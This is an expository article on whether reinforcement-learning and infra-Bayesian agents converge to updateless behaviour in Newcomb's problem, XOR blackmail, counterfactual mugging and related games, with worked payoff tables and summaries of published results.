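# Whether learning agents converge to updateless behaviour in Newcomb-like problems and in games with one another

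## What it means for a learning agent to become updateless

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a highly reliable predictor called Omega forecast the agent's choice and put the million in box B only if it expected the agent to one-box. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

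| | Omega expected one-boxing | Omega expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever Omega did, but agents who do so nearly always leave with $1,000, while agents who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million.

Causal decision theory ranks actions by what they cause, and since the contents of box B are already settled, an agent that follows it takes both boxes. Evidential decision theory ranks actions by their expected payoff given that the agent takes them, and since one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, an evidential agent takes only that box. Updateless decision theory ranks policies, which are rules for what the agent does after every possible history of actions and observations. An updateless agent follows the policy that is best as judged before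 any observation, whatever it then observes. One-boxing earns a million, so the updateless agent one-boxes.

Evidential and updateless agents agree here because the agent learns nothing relevant before it chooses. Brittany Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* works through XOR blackmail, where they disagree. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict whether the owner will pay. He sends a letter only if either there are no termites and the owner will pay $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. For an owner who receives the letter, paying is evidence that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. An updateless owner compares the average costs of the two policies before any letter arrives, and refuses. The chance of termites is 1% under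 either policy, so paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and refusing costs 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

A causal agent refuses too, but it is the one that gets only $1,000 in Newcomb's problem. Defenders of causal decision theory answer that anyone can invent a predictor that punishes one kind of agent, so low earnings alone prove little. The usual reply is that the test is fair because Omega responds only to which boxes the agent takes, not to how it reasons. For learning agents, fairness becomes a precise mathematical condition.

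### Why repeat the problem

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion who developed the theory of infra-Bayesianism with Alexander Appel, objects that each side of this debate starts with an agent that already has a model of the right form. In her view, nobody asks where the agent got its model, or whether any amount of experience could have taught it one. Evidential decision theory uses a probability distribution over actions and outcomes, and causal decision theory uses a network of physical causes. Updateless theory and its close relatives need a stranger model, a network with "logical" links between the agent's decision and Omega's prediction of it.

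The omission matters because experience may not settle which model is right. If an agent has found box B full every time it took one box, its data fit both the hypothesis that its choice fills the box and the hypothesis that Omega foresaw its choice. A theory whose advice depends on which is true needs information that the agent does not have. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy proposed starting with an agent that encounters the situation and tries to work out what is going on, then asking which model and which behaviour it converges to.

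A learning agent needs evidence, and the simplest way to supply it is to repeat the same problem. It is fair to object that this changes the subject, since much of the appeal of updateless reasoning lies in encounters that happen once, and repetition can introduce ordinary motives such as concern for one's reputation. Kosoy replies that the repeated problems are easier but far from trivial. Standard learning algorithms come to one-box in repeated Newcomb's problem but fail in some related problems. That seems a good reason to start with repeated problems, but a theorem about the repeated problem does not by itself establish the same result for the original, and encounters between agents that meet only once remain largely unsolved.

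### Policies, regret and the long run

The formal setting is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each step the agent takes an action, receives an observation and collects a reward between 0 and 1. An ordinary environment is a function that takes the history so far and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible next observation. In a Newcomb-like problem, those probabilities also depend on the agent's policy, including what the agent would have done in situations that never come up. Gelb formally defines such a problem as a function from a policy and the observations so far to a distribution over the next observation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions ordinary examples, such as human drivers who anticipate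 how an autonomous car drives and users who adapt to a recommendation system.

To compare policies over an endless sequence of rounds one has to weigh early rewards against late ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of the next round's reward relative to this round's. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the total is

U = (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …),

where the factor (1 − γ) keeps U between 0 and 1. The regret of a policy is the gap between the expected U of the best policy for the true problem and the expected U of the policy that the agent followed. An agent that starts out ignorant will always have some regret, since it has to try things. But even if it earns nothing at all in its first N rounds, those rounds carry only 1 − γᴺ of the total weight. For N = 100 that is about 63% when γ is 0.99, and about 1% when γ is 0.9999. As γ approaches 1, any fixed period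 of trial and error becomes almost free.

A set of hypotheses is a learnable class if one family of policies, with a policy for each γ, has regret tending to zero on every member of the set as γ approaches 1. Suppose an agent in repeated Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor two-boxes in a fraction q of the rounds, weighted by discount. It averages 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000q dollars a round, while the best policy averages 1,000,000. Its regret is therefore 999,000q dollars, which tends to zero only if q does. An agent becomes updateless in this sense if it ends up earning what the best policy chosen in advance would have earned, however it reasons.

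Not every class is learnable, even without predictors. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (Gelb, 2025) uses an example from the computer scientist Marcus Hutter in which the first move determines all later reward. In one environment, going left leads to heaven, with full reward for ever, and going right leads to hell, with none. In a second environment, the directions are swapped. An agent that goes left with probability p has regret 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second, so its regret is at least a half in one of them, however close γ is to 1. Irreversible mistakes like this are called traps. Repeating the same problem from scratch each round avoids them, because a wrong choice of boxes loses money only in that round.

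### When the truth is not among the hypotheses

The classical learner is Bayesian. It begins with a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses that each describe an environment completely, and it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the hypotheses that best predicted its observations. If a countable class of environments is learnable, and the prior gives every member some weight, then the policies that are optimal under the prior learn the class. This guarantee requires the true environment to be in the class, so it does not hold in non-realizable settings, where no hypothesis describes the true environment exactly.

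In an example from the explainer *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* (2022), the world consists of two bits, and the agent gives positive probability to (0,0), (0,1) and (1,0) but none to (1,1), which is the true world. When it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain, wrongly, that the second is 0. More data may not prevent such errors. A learner might treat a sequence as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias when the sequence is actually one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each long run, the learner gives about two-thirds probability to the face that just came up, which will not appear at all in the next run.

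Predictors make non-realizability hard to avoid. A Bayesian agent has to compute with its hypotheses, so each of them must take less compute to run than the agent as a whole. Omega can simulate the agent, so running Omega takes at least as much compute as running the agent. A perfect model of Omega would also create a paradox of self-reference, because the agent could look up Omega's prediction of its next move and do the opposite. Two learners of equal power face the same difficulties with each other. A much stronger learner can contain a model of a weaker one, but two learners usually cannot each contain a model of the other, which game theorists study as the grain-of-truth problem. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) make the general point in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that realizability works only when the agent is more expressive than its environment, and that it can fail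 when two players run similar source code or when one can predict the other.

A reader of *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation* objected to a looser version of this argument, which says that an agent cannot hold a complete description of itself. The reader pointed out that programs can contain complete descriptions of themselves, and that a description of a large world can be compressed enough to store if that world is likely. The objection is right about storage but weaker against the argument from computing cost, because an agent may have Omega's source code and still lack the time to run it before choosing.

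### Sets of distributions and the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is a way to learn without a complete description of the world. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), Appel and Kosoy asked only that the agent learn and exploit some properties of the true environment, rather than learn the environment itself. A hypothesis is then the set of all environments that have a given property.

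Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and the agent knows only that at most 25 are red. Let p be the probability of drawing red. The agent's hypothesis is the whole interval from 0 to 0.25, with no view about which values are likelier. The interval contains every mixture of its members, as it should, because if the urn could have been filled in either of two ways, a coin toss could have decided between them. The agent is then offered two bets, of which it may take one or neither.

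| Choice | Average gain | If p = 0 | If p = 0.25 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black: win $1 or lose $2 | 1 − 3p | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.25 |
| Red: win $5 or lose $1 | 6p − 1 | −$1.00 | $0.50 | −$1.00 |
| No bet | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The worst-case value of a choice is its lowest average gain over the set. Under the maximin rule, the agent picks the choice with the highest worst-case value, so it bets on black and gains at least 25 cents a draw on average. A Bayesian has to choose a prior first. One who thinks every number of red balls from 0 to 25 is equally likely also bets on black, while one who is sure there are exactly 25 red balls bets on red.

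Learning enters when the agent has several such sets and does not know which of them hold. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the exact definitions for repeated decisions. A hypothesis M assigns to each action a a closed, convex set M(a) of probability distributions over observations. In every round the environment may draw on any distribution in that set, and its pick may depend on everything that has happened so far. The value of M is the best worst case that it allows,

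V(M) = max over actions a of the min over P in M(a) of the expected reward under P,

and the regret over T rounds is T × V(M) minus the expected total reward, for the environment within M that is hardest on the agent. The yardstick is thus what an agent could secure if it knew M and nothing more.

The agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open, and several hypotheses can be true at once. If the urn never holds more than 10 red balls, then "at most 25" and "at most 10" are both correct. Under the tighter hypothesis, the bet on black is worth at least 70 cents a draw, so an agent with low regret on both must eventually earn about 70 cents or more, where 25 would have been enough for the looser one. Such learning is possible in practice for at least some classes of hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak prove that a fast algorithm keeps regret to roughly the square root of T in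 a family of linear problems, though they also show that small extensions of that family are computationally intractable.

Caution can still increase regret when most worlds are safe, as Aryal and colleagues found in a small simulation. One lever gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.7, but in "risky" worlds the better lever also occasionally caused a loss of 1,000. Their infra-Bayesian agent planned for the worse of the two kinds of world, while a Bayesian agent started out 99% sure that its world was safe. When 99% of worlds were risky, median regret was about 610 for the Bayesian agent and 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian one. When 99% were safe, matching the Bayesian agent's prior, its median regret was 0.4 and the infra-Bayesian agent's was 39.6.

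For Newcomb's problem, the hypothesis is a set with one environment for each prediction that Omega might have made. The agent does not need to model how Omega arrives at its prediction, and a device called Nirvana handles the cases in which the prediction would be false. Whether this makes a learner updateless is a mathematical question with two parts. The first is whether a single learner, facing predictors that it cannot model, comes to earn what the best policy chosen in advance would have earned. The second is whether several such learners, each too complex for the others to model, reach outcomes that are good for all of them when they interact, or only what each could have secured alone.

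## Newcomb's problem played many times

In each round of the repeated game, Omega makes a new prediction about the same agent, which then chooses, sees whether box B was full and collects the money. The agent starts with no idea of how box B gets filled. A very simple learner keeps one running average of its earnings from rounds when it took only box B and another from rounds when it took both boxes. It usually picks the action with the higher average and occasionally tries the other.

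Suppose Omega predicts each choice correctly 90% of the time. The first eight rounds might go like this:

| Round | Agent takes | Omega was | Reward | Average for one-boxing | Average for two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both | Right | $1,000 | none yet | $1,000 |
| 2 | B only | Right | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| 3 | B only | Wrong | $0 | $500,000 | $1,000 |
| 4 | B only | Right | $1,000,000 | $666,667 | $1,000 |
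| 5 | Both | Wrong | $1,001,000 | $666,667 | $501,000 |
| 6 | B only | Right | $1,000,000 | $750,000 | $501,000 |
| 7 | Both | Right | $1,000 | $750,000 | $334,333 |
| 8 | B only | Right | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $334,333 |

Omega made two mistakes in eight rounds, more than its usual rate, and one-boxing is still well ahead. Over many rounds, the average for one-boxing approaches 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and the average for two-boxing approaches 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000. If Omega's accuracy is α, one-boxing earns an average of $1,000,000α and two-boxing earns $1,001,000 − $1,000,000α, so one-boxing earns more whenever α is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than chance.

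The argument for taking both boxes depends on comparing the two actions with the contents of box B held fixed. The learner cannot make that comparison when it chooses, because it sees the contents only afterwards. It instead compares the average payoff of each action, and box B was usually full in the rounds where it took only that box and usually empty in the rounds where it took both.

Kosoy concludes that virtually any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm converges to one-boxing in this game. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) supports this with simulations in which unmodified learning algorithms end up maximising expected utility in Newcomb's problem, which means one-boxing if the predictor is accurate enough. Bounded inductive agents, which test competing claims about what each option will earn, also learn to one-box.

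"Reasonable" covers two conditions. The learner has to try both actions, because a learner that never experimented after round 1 would have taken both boxes forever. Omega also has to predict the experiments as accurately as the ordinary choices. If the agent experimented by tossing a coin that Omega could not predict, box B would be full equally often whichever way the coin fell, so two-boxing would earn $1,000 more on average.

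### "Causal" and "evidential" learners

A reinforcement learner one-boxes, even though it resembles a causal decision theorist in modelling its actions as uncaused and its observations as effects of those actions. According to Kosoy, this is because the "causes" in a learned model need not be physical causes. The learner comes to treat taking one box as the cause of the money appearing, and nothing it observes contradicts this.

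It may then seem more natural to call such a learner evidential. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, considers an agent that faces a series of similar Newcomb-like problems and repeats the actions that high rewards have followed, a rule psychologists call the law of effect. He shows that this rule leads to evidential decision theory. The proof, which he calls trivial, is that the average reward that followed an action estimates the expected reward given that action, which is the quantity an evidential agent maximises.

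In XOR blackmail, an evidential learner does not learn the updateless policy, which is to refuse. Suppose the homeowner faces the blackmailer every year and tracks the average cost of paying and of refusing, counting only the years when a letter arrives. In those years the house is sound whenever the homeowner pays and has termites whenever the homeowner refuses, so the homeowner learns to pay, although always refusing costs less overall. The blackmailer sends letters in years without termites only because the homeowner is willing to pay, but the averages leave out the cost of receiving these letters because they cover only what happens after a letter arrives. Ordinary learners also fail in counterfactual mugging, where the reward depends on what the agent would have done in a situation that did not occur.

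Kosoy has sketched how an infra-Bayesian agent would stop paying the blackmailer. One of its hypotheses could be that termites come in 1% of years, whether or not a letter arrives and whether or not the owner pays. This hypothesis does not specify when letters come, but an owner who knew only this could limit the average loss to $10,000 by always refusing. An agent with low regret on the hypothesis must do about as well in the long run, which it cannot do if it keeps paying. The agent may also hold the hypothesis that paying prevents termites, which fits everything it has seen. But that hypothesis guarantees very little because it does not constrain what happens in years without a letter, so it gives the agent no reason to accept a larger loss. The argument is informal and assumes that the agent's hypotheses form a learnable class.

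If ordinary reinforcement learning is evidential, a causal learner is hard to define. Statisticians infer causes by intervening, that is, by setting a variable from outside the system and watching what changes. Kosoy points out that an agent's choices do not count as interventions when Omega can foresee them. To learn that its choice has no physical effect on box B, the agent would need to choose in a way that Omega could not foresee.

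The decision theory that an agent's behaviour matches can also depend on the overseer who rewards it. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, studies an agent that tries to maximise a score from an overseer. If the overseer in Newcomb's problem sees how much money the agent made and bases the score on that, the agent's own decision theory determines what it does. In another version, the overseer sees only which boxes the agent took and has to estimate the money. With a 90% accurate predictor, an evidential overseer scores one-boxing at 900,000 and two-boxing at 101,000. A causal overseer who thinks box B has a 50% chance of being full, whatever the agent does, scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent takes whichever option scores higher, so the overseer's decision theory determines the choice. Oesterheld assumes that the agent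 already has a model of the world, and he leaves open which decision theory, if any, describes current learning algorithms.

### Predictors weaker than the agent

So far, Omega has been at least as powerful as the agent. When Omega is weaker, Kosoy gives two answers, depending on how Omega predicts.

The first case is a predictor that learns from the agent's past choices. The simplest example fills box B if the agent one-boxed in the previous round and leaves it empty otherwise. An agent that always one-boxes then earns $1,000,000 a round (after the first), one that always two-boxes earns $1,000, and one that alternates earns $1,001,000 and $0 in turn, or $500,500 on average. The agent is powerful enough to include the predictor among its hypotheses, so it can learn that one-boxing for long enough gets the box filled. Kosoy says that it converges to one-boxing.

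This takes a slightly better learner than the one in the table. Two-boxing after a run of one-boxing pays $1,001,000 immediately, and the penalty comes a round later, so the learner has to credit each action with later rewards as well as the immediate one, and has to value those later rewards. Taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 in the next round, which is worthwhile only if the discount factor γ is below 0.001. Kosoy accepts that an agent that discounts so steeply should two-box, but considers the case unimportant for learning because an agent that hardly values the future has no time to learn anything.

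Kosoy says that the agent converges to two-boxing if the predictor analyses its source code and ignores its choices. Nothing the agent does in any round changes what it finds in box B later, and a weak predictor cannot follow the agent's reasoning closely enough to match its choices. The contents of box B are therefore independent of the agent's choices, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever box B contains.

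Some decision theorists find this unsatisfactory. If an agent were simple enough for the predictor to see that it would one-box, it would find a million dollars in the box, so the stronger agent seems to lose money by being clever. The puzzle is called "agent simulates predictor" because the agent can work out what the predictor will do and then take both boxes. Kosoy doubts that it is always a fair test. In the extreme case, the "predictor" could be a one-line program that always defects, with a comment in the code claiming that it does so only because it knows its opponent will defect. It would be odd to blame an agent for doing badly against that program, since no agent could do well.

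Kosoy thinks the agent does learn to cooperate in a less extreme case. At the start of each round, the predictor reads the agent's code and current state and tries to simulate its choice. It succeeds if the agent runs only programs that the predictor can also run, and otherwise it may leave box B empty. The agent can then learn the hypothesis that box B is full if it runs only programs the predictor can run and takes one box. Under this hypothesis, the agent is guaranteed a million dollars a round by doing so, and no policy does better if the agent cannot exploit the predictor. So the agent may still learn to one-box when the predictor reads its code, provided that it can change the prediction by something it does, such as thinking less. Kosoy's sketch gives no proof, and it requires hypotheses in which running a program can affect the outside world.

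### Predictors that read probabilities

Another kind of code-reading predictor knows the probability that the agent will take each action, but not how the agent's random draw will turn out. This kind causes problems however powerful it is. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), proved how a large family of standard learners behaves in this setting.

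Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for the probability of each next state, a rule for the reward, and a discount factor. In a Newcomblike decision process, both rules also depend on the agent's policy, which Bell and colleagues define as the probability of each action in each state. Most of their examples have a single state and give no weight to later rounds. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills box B with probability p. When the box is full, the reward is 10 for one-boxing and 15 for two-boxing. When it is empty, the rewards are 0 and 5.

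| Probability of one-boxing (p) | Average reward when it one-boxes (10p) | Average reward when it two-boxes (10p + 5) | Average reward overall (5 + 5p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

The last column rises with p, so always one-boxing is the best policy. But in every row two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that keeps an average payoff for each action, and one-boxes 90% of the time, finds that one-boxing pays 9 and two-boxing pays 14. As it shifts towards two-boxing, both averages fall but the gap stays at 5. If it settles at all, it settles on two-boxing and earns 5 a round, half the 10 it would earn by always one-boxing.

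Value-based learners estimate the value of each action in each state and choose by those estimates. Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest value when that policy is the one predicted. They prove a general theorem that if a value-based learner's policy converges, it converges to a ratifiable policy, at least in the states it visits infinitely often. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to two-box.

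The proof assumes that, in the limit, the learner almost always takes an action whose estimated value is at or near the highest, and that if its policy converges, its estimates converge to the true values under that policy. If such a learner converged to a policy that sometimes took an inferior action, its estimates would eventually reflect the difference and it would move away from that action, which contradicts the convergence. The second assumption holds for several standard algorithms, including Q-learning and SARSA, if they store a separate value for each state and action, try every action infinitely often and use suitable learning rates. Rewards and transitions must also vary continuously with the policy.

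A learner that does not keep exploring forever may never discover that two-boxing pays more. For such learners, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the actions a learner keeps taking must have equal value. Any policy that always takes the same action meets this condition, including one-boxing. A learner could therefore end up one-boxing because it stopped exploring, which gives little reason to expect good results in general.

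The theorem also doesn't guarantee that learners find the best ratifiable policy. Suppose an agent plays a coordination game against an opponent that draws its move from the same policy. Both get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing b is ratifiable, because when the agent occasionally tries a, its opponent plays b and the agent gets nothing. The agent can keep choosing b forever, although it would get twice as much by always choosing a.

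Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a problem that Allan Gibbard and William Harper published in the 1970s, the agent must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects the agent to be. In Bell and colleagues' version, Death picks each city with the same probability as the agent does, and the agent gets 10 for surviving and 0 for dying. If the agent goes to Damascus with probability p, it earns 20p(1 − p) on average. The best policy is to toss a fair coin, which earns 5 on average and is also the only ratifiable policy.

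A common learner, ε-greedy, takes the action that currently looks best except for a small chance ε of trying something else. It cannot learn to choose between two actions with equal probability, because it always favours one. Suppose it goes to Damascus 95% of the time. Death usually goes there too, so the average reward is only 0.5 in Damascus but 9.5 in Aleppo. The learner eventually switches to favouring Aleppo, Death follows, and the cycle repeats in reverse. With these probabilities its average reward is 0.95 a round, and this falls towards zero as it experiments less. It may well spend half of its days in each city over the long run, but this doesn't help it, because Death responds to each day's probabilities rather than the long-run average.

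Softmax learners do better here. They choose every action with some probability, which rises smoothly with the action's estimated value, and they slowly reduce the randomness. Bell and colleagues tested them on a variant in which dying in Aleppo gives a reward of 5. The only ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of about 6.7. They ran the softmax learner at least 20,000 times for each rate of reduction, and it converged reliably when the randomness fell slowly enough.

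Even slow reduction is not always enough for convergence. Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with equal probability. Whenever a softmax learner comes close to that policy, its expected next step takes it further away, and they prove that its policy almost surely never converges. They conjecture, with simulations as evidence, that the same holds for rock-paper-scissors against an opponent whose move probabilities match the agent's, when a win scores 1 and a loss scores −10.

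These results are compatible with Kosoy's claim about repeated Newcomb's problem. Bell and colleagues note that in most versions the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy, and the agent cannot randomise unpredictably. This makes the problem an ordinary Markov decision process, in which a value-based learner one-boxes. They consider their version more realistic for AI, because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly while someone who has its source code knows the probabilities. The same algorithm can therefore look evidential against one predictor and causal against another.

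A similar effect may occur in language models. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports an initial demonstration in which reinforcement learning in prisoner's dilemmas between copies of Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 made the model more favourable to causal decision theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Ratifiability may explain the result. If two copies draw their moves independently from the same probabilities, defecting earns more on average than cooperating, however likely the copies are to cooperate, just as two-boxing earns more than one-boxing. The size of the effect in more realistic training is unknown.

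One remedy is to learn the values of policies instead of actions. In the Newcomb table above, a learner that tried each of the three values of p for a long stretch would record averages of 5, 7.5 and 10, and would choose to one-box. Bell and colleagues mention this approach but say it remains to be seen whether it is practical. Even with two actions there are infinitely many policies, and the set of policies grows with the number of states. Kosoy also thinks that the version of the problem in which the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities is harder to learn, because the agent can hardly discover this response from experience. Kosoy thinks an infra-Bayesian hypothesis could probably describe such a predictor, but that it would be complex.

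### A planner that knows the rules

Aryal and colleagues built an infra-Bayesian agent that compares whole policies. In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing.

| | Predicted to one-box | Predicted to two-box |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent two-boxes | 11 | 1 |

The predictor reads the agent's probability p of one-boxing. If its accuracy is α, it predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). That probability equals p when α = 1, and one half when α = 0.5, whatever the value of p.

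An agent that always one-boxes earns 10α on average. One that always two-boxes earns 1 when the predictor is right and 11 when it is wrong, which comes to α + 11(1 − α) = 11 − 10α. The two are equal when

10α = 11 − 10α,

so α = 11/20 = 0.55. Mixing does not help, because the average reward for a general p is (11 − 10α) + p(20α − 11), a straight line in p. Above 0.55 the line slopes upwards and the agent should always one-box, and below 0.55 it should always two-box. At exactly 0.55 every policy earns 5.5.

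Aryal and colleagues ran their infra-Bayesian agent against predictors of varying accuracy, averaging over 1,000 episodes, and it consistently chose the best policy. A value-based learner would find that two-boxing yields 1 more at every p. If it met the conditions of Bell's theorem and converged, it would two-box and earn 1 a round against a perfect predictor, while the infra-Bayesian agent earns 10.

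But Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, and they say that there is nothing to be learned in this setting, so the comparison is not between two learners. The agent calculates the value of each policy on a list of candidates and picks the highest, without updating its beliefs about the game between rounds. The experiment therefore tests planning, and provides no evidence that an agent without this information would converge to one-boxing. It does not really test the worst-case rule either, since an agent that knows the environment exactly has no other possible environments to guard against. Any planner that evaluated policies by expected reward would have made the same choices. The same applies to Death in Damascus and the coordination game, where Aryal and colleagues report that their approach also finds the best policy.

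Their agent does learn in other tests, which have no predictor. In four games with two levers that pay off at fixed but unknown rates, they gave it a single hypothesis containing the same prior that an ordinary Bayesian agent used. The two agents behaved identically, as the theory requires. Their agent also learned in the simulation with occasional losses of 1,000.

In another test, the agent deliberately did not learn. The chance of a reward could change at every step, between 0.3 and 0.7 for one lever and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the other. The agent always pulled the second lever, which guaranteed an average reward of at least 0.4, and would have done so even if the first had given more reward for a long time. This is sensible if an adversary may be setting the chances, since a run of good results could be meant to lure the agent into switching. A test of convergence in Newcomb's problem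 would have to withhold the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and let the agent learn from its rewards that its policy affects what is in the box.

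## Counterfactual mugging when the agent knows the rules

In counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, Omega tosses a fair coin and tells the agent how it landed. On tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if and only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent knows these rules and that Omega predicts reliably.

Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. An updateless agent therefore pays, even though it already knows that the coin fell tails and that it will get nothing in return. Causal and evidential agents both refuse at that point, because paying the $100 neither causes any gain nor is evidence of one.

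An ordinary learner also refuses. Suppose the game repeats and the learner averages the rewards that followed each action, as in repeated Newcomb's problem. Paying always loses $100 and refusing costs nothing, so the averages are −$100 and $0 from the start. The $10,000 prizes come only on heads, when the agent has no choice to make, so they count towards neither average. If the learner pays one time in twenty as an experiment, and Omega foresees this, the learner wins the prize in about one heads round in twenty, but nothing in its records connects the prize with paying. Crediting actions with later rewards doesn't help a standard learner either, because the next round starts from the same state whatever the learner did in this one and so adds the same future value to both actions. The learner ends up refusing and earns about $0 a round instead of $4,950.

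The same learner also fails in XOR blackmail, because the homeowner's averages leave out the cost of attracting letters. In both problems, a policy's value depends partly on what happens in a branch where the agent makes no choice.

### One environment for each prediction

An ordinary environment responds to the agent's actions, while Omega responds to the agent's policy. Appel and Kosoy therefore write a separate ordinary environment for each policy Omega might have foreseen. This is like fixing x at each of its possible values in a function of x and y, which leaves a family of functions of y alone.

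Counterfactual mugging has two policies, paying and refusing, so it needs two environments, one for each policy Omega could have predicted. On heads, the agent receives $10,000 if Omega predicted paying and nothing if Omega predicted refusing. On tails, Omega asks for $100 in both environments, and the agent can pay or refuse in either. The hypothesis is the set containing these two environments and their mixtures, and the agent assigns no probabilities to the members of this set.

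| | Omega foresaw paying | Omega foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | $4,950 | −$50 | −$50 |
| Agent refuses | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |

With this table, an agent using the maximin rule refuses to pay. Paying looks bad because its worst case is a world in which Omega made a mistake, and the rules of the problem exclude that world.

Nirvana, an imaginary outcome of maximal reward, removes such worlds from consideration. The agent receives it whenever its action contradicts the policy that Omega foresaw. Appel and Kosoy at first took the reward to be infinite. If an agent pays although Omega foresaw that it would refuse, then half the time the coin lands heads and the agent gets nothing, and half the time it lands tails and the agent goes to Nirvana. Its average reward is ½ × 0 + ½ × ∞ = ∞.

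| | Omega foresaw paying | Omega foresaw refusing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent pays | $4,950 | ∞ | $4,950 |
| Agent refuses | ∞ | $0 | $0 |

An infinite value is never the worst case, so the rule now ranks the two policies by their expected value when Omega predicts correctly. Paying is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $0. The agent plans for the environment in which it never reaches Nirvana, so it isn't paying in the hope of getting there.

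A finite reward for Nirvana is enough here. If Nirvana is worth N dollars, paying has an expected value of N/2 when Omega predicted refusal, and this has to be at least $4,950. N must therefore be at least $9,900, so the game's top prize of $10,000 is just enough. Later versions of the theory set Nirvana's value to the maximum ordinary reward, which makes the mathematics simpler but covers fewer problems.

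The same construction makes the agent refuse to pay in XOR blackmail. If the blackmailer predicted that the owner would pay, he sends the letter only in the 99% of cases without termites. If he predicted that the owner would refuse, he sends it only in the 1% of cases with termites. An owner who gets the letter and does the opposite of what was predicted goes to Nirvana. This rules out false predictions, so the agent compares only the average costs of the two policies, and refusing costs less. Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* includes both problems among its examples of infra-Bayesian agents choosing well where older decision theories fail.

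If Omega is unreliable, the environments still differ in the policy that Omega examined, but each includes some chance that Omega misreads it. If Omega is right 90% of the time, paying is worth ½ × $9,000 − $50 = $4,450 on average, and refusing is worth ½ × $1,000 = $500. Paying is better whenever Omega's accuracy is above 50.5%.

The agent's policies must be deterministic. An agent that paid with probability one half would have some chance of contradicting either prediction. With an infinite Nirvana, its worst-case expected utility would then be infinite, and randomising would look like the best policy. Appel and Kosoy instead treat randomising as an action. The agent can choose to toss a coin, but the coin is part of the environment and may be biased, or Omega may be able to predict how it lands.

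### Agreement with the updateless choice

Appel and Kosoy prove that this approach agrees with updateless decision theory in general, in a theorem they call "Maximin UDT". Let S be a set of environments that may respond to the agent's policy, and let U be any utility function. For each policy π, let Θ(π) be the set of probability distributions over histories that π can produce in the environments in S. In counterfactual mugging, S has one member, Θ(pay) contains an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100, and Θ(refuse) contains the certainty of $0. The theorem is that the same policies maximise both

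- the lowest expected U over the environments e in S, when the agent follows π and e responds to π, and
- the lowest expected U over the infra-Bayesian hypothesis built from Θ(π).

If S contains only one environment, that environment is the worst case, and the policy that maximises expected U in it is the updateless choice.

This is largely a restatement, but Appel and Kosoy still have to prove that the raw sets Θ(π) can be turned into a legitimate hypothesis without changing which policy is best. The conversion requires adding mixtures and limits and then rescaling, and they show that it applies the same scale and shift to the value of every policy.

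The theorem also requires of S that changes to the agent's policy in the distant future have little effect on what happens now. This allows an Omega that fills box B if it foresees one-boxing in each of the next 100 rounds, but excludes one that fills it only if the agent will one-box forever, because changing the plan for round one million would alter round one.

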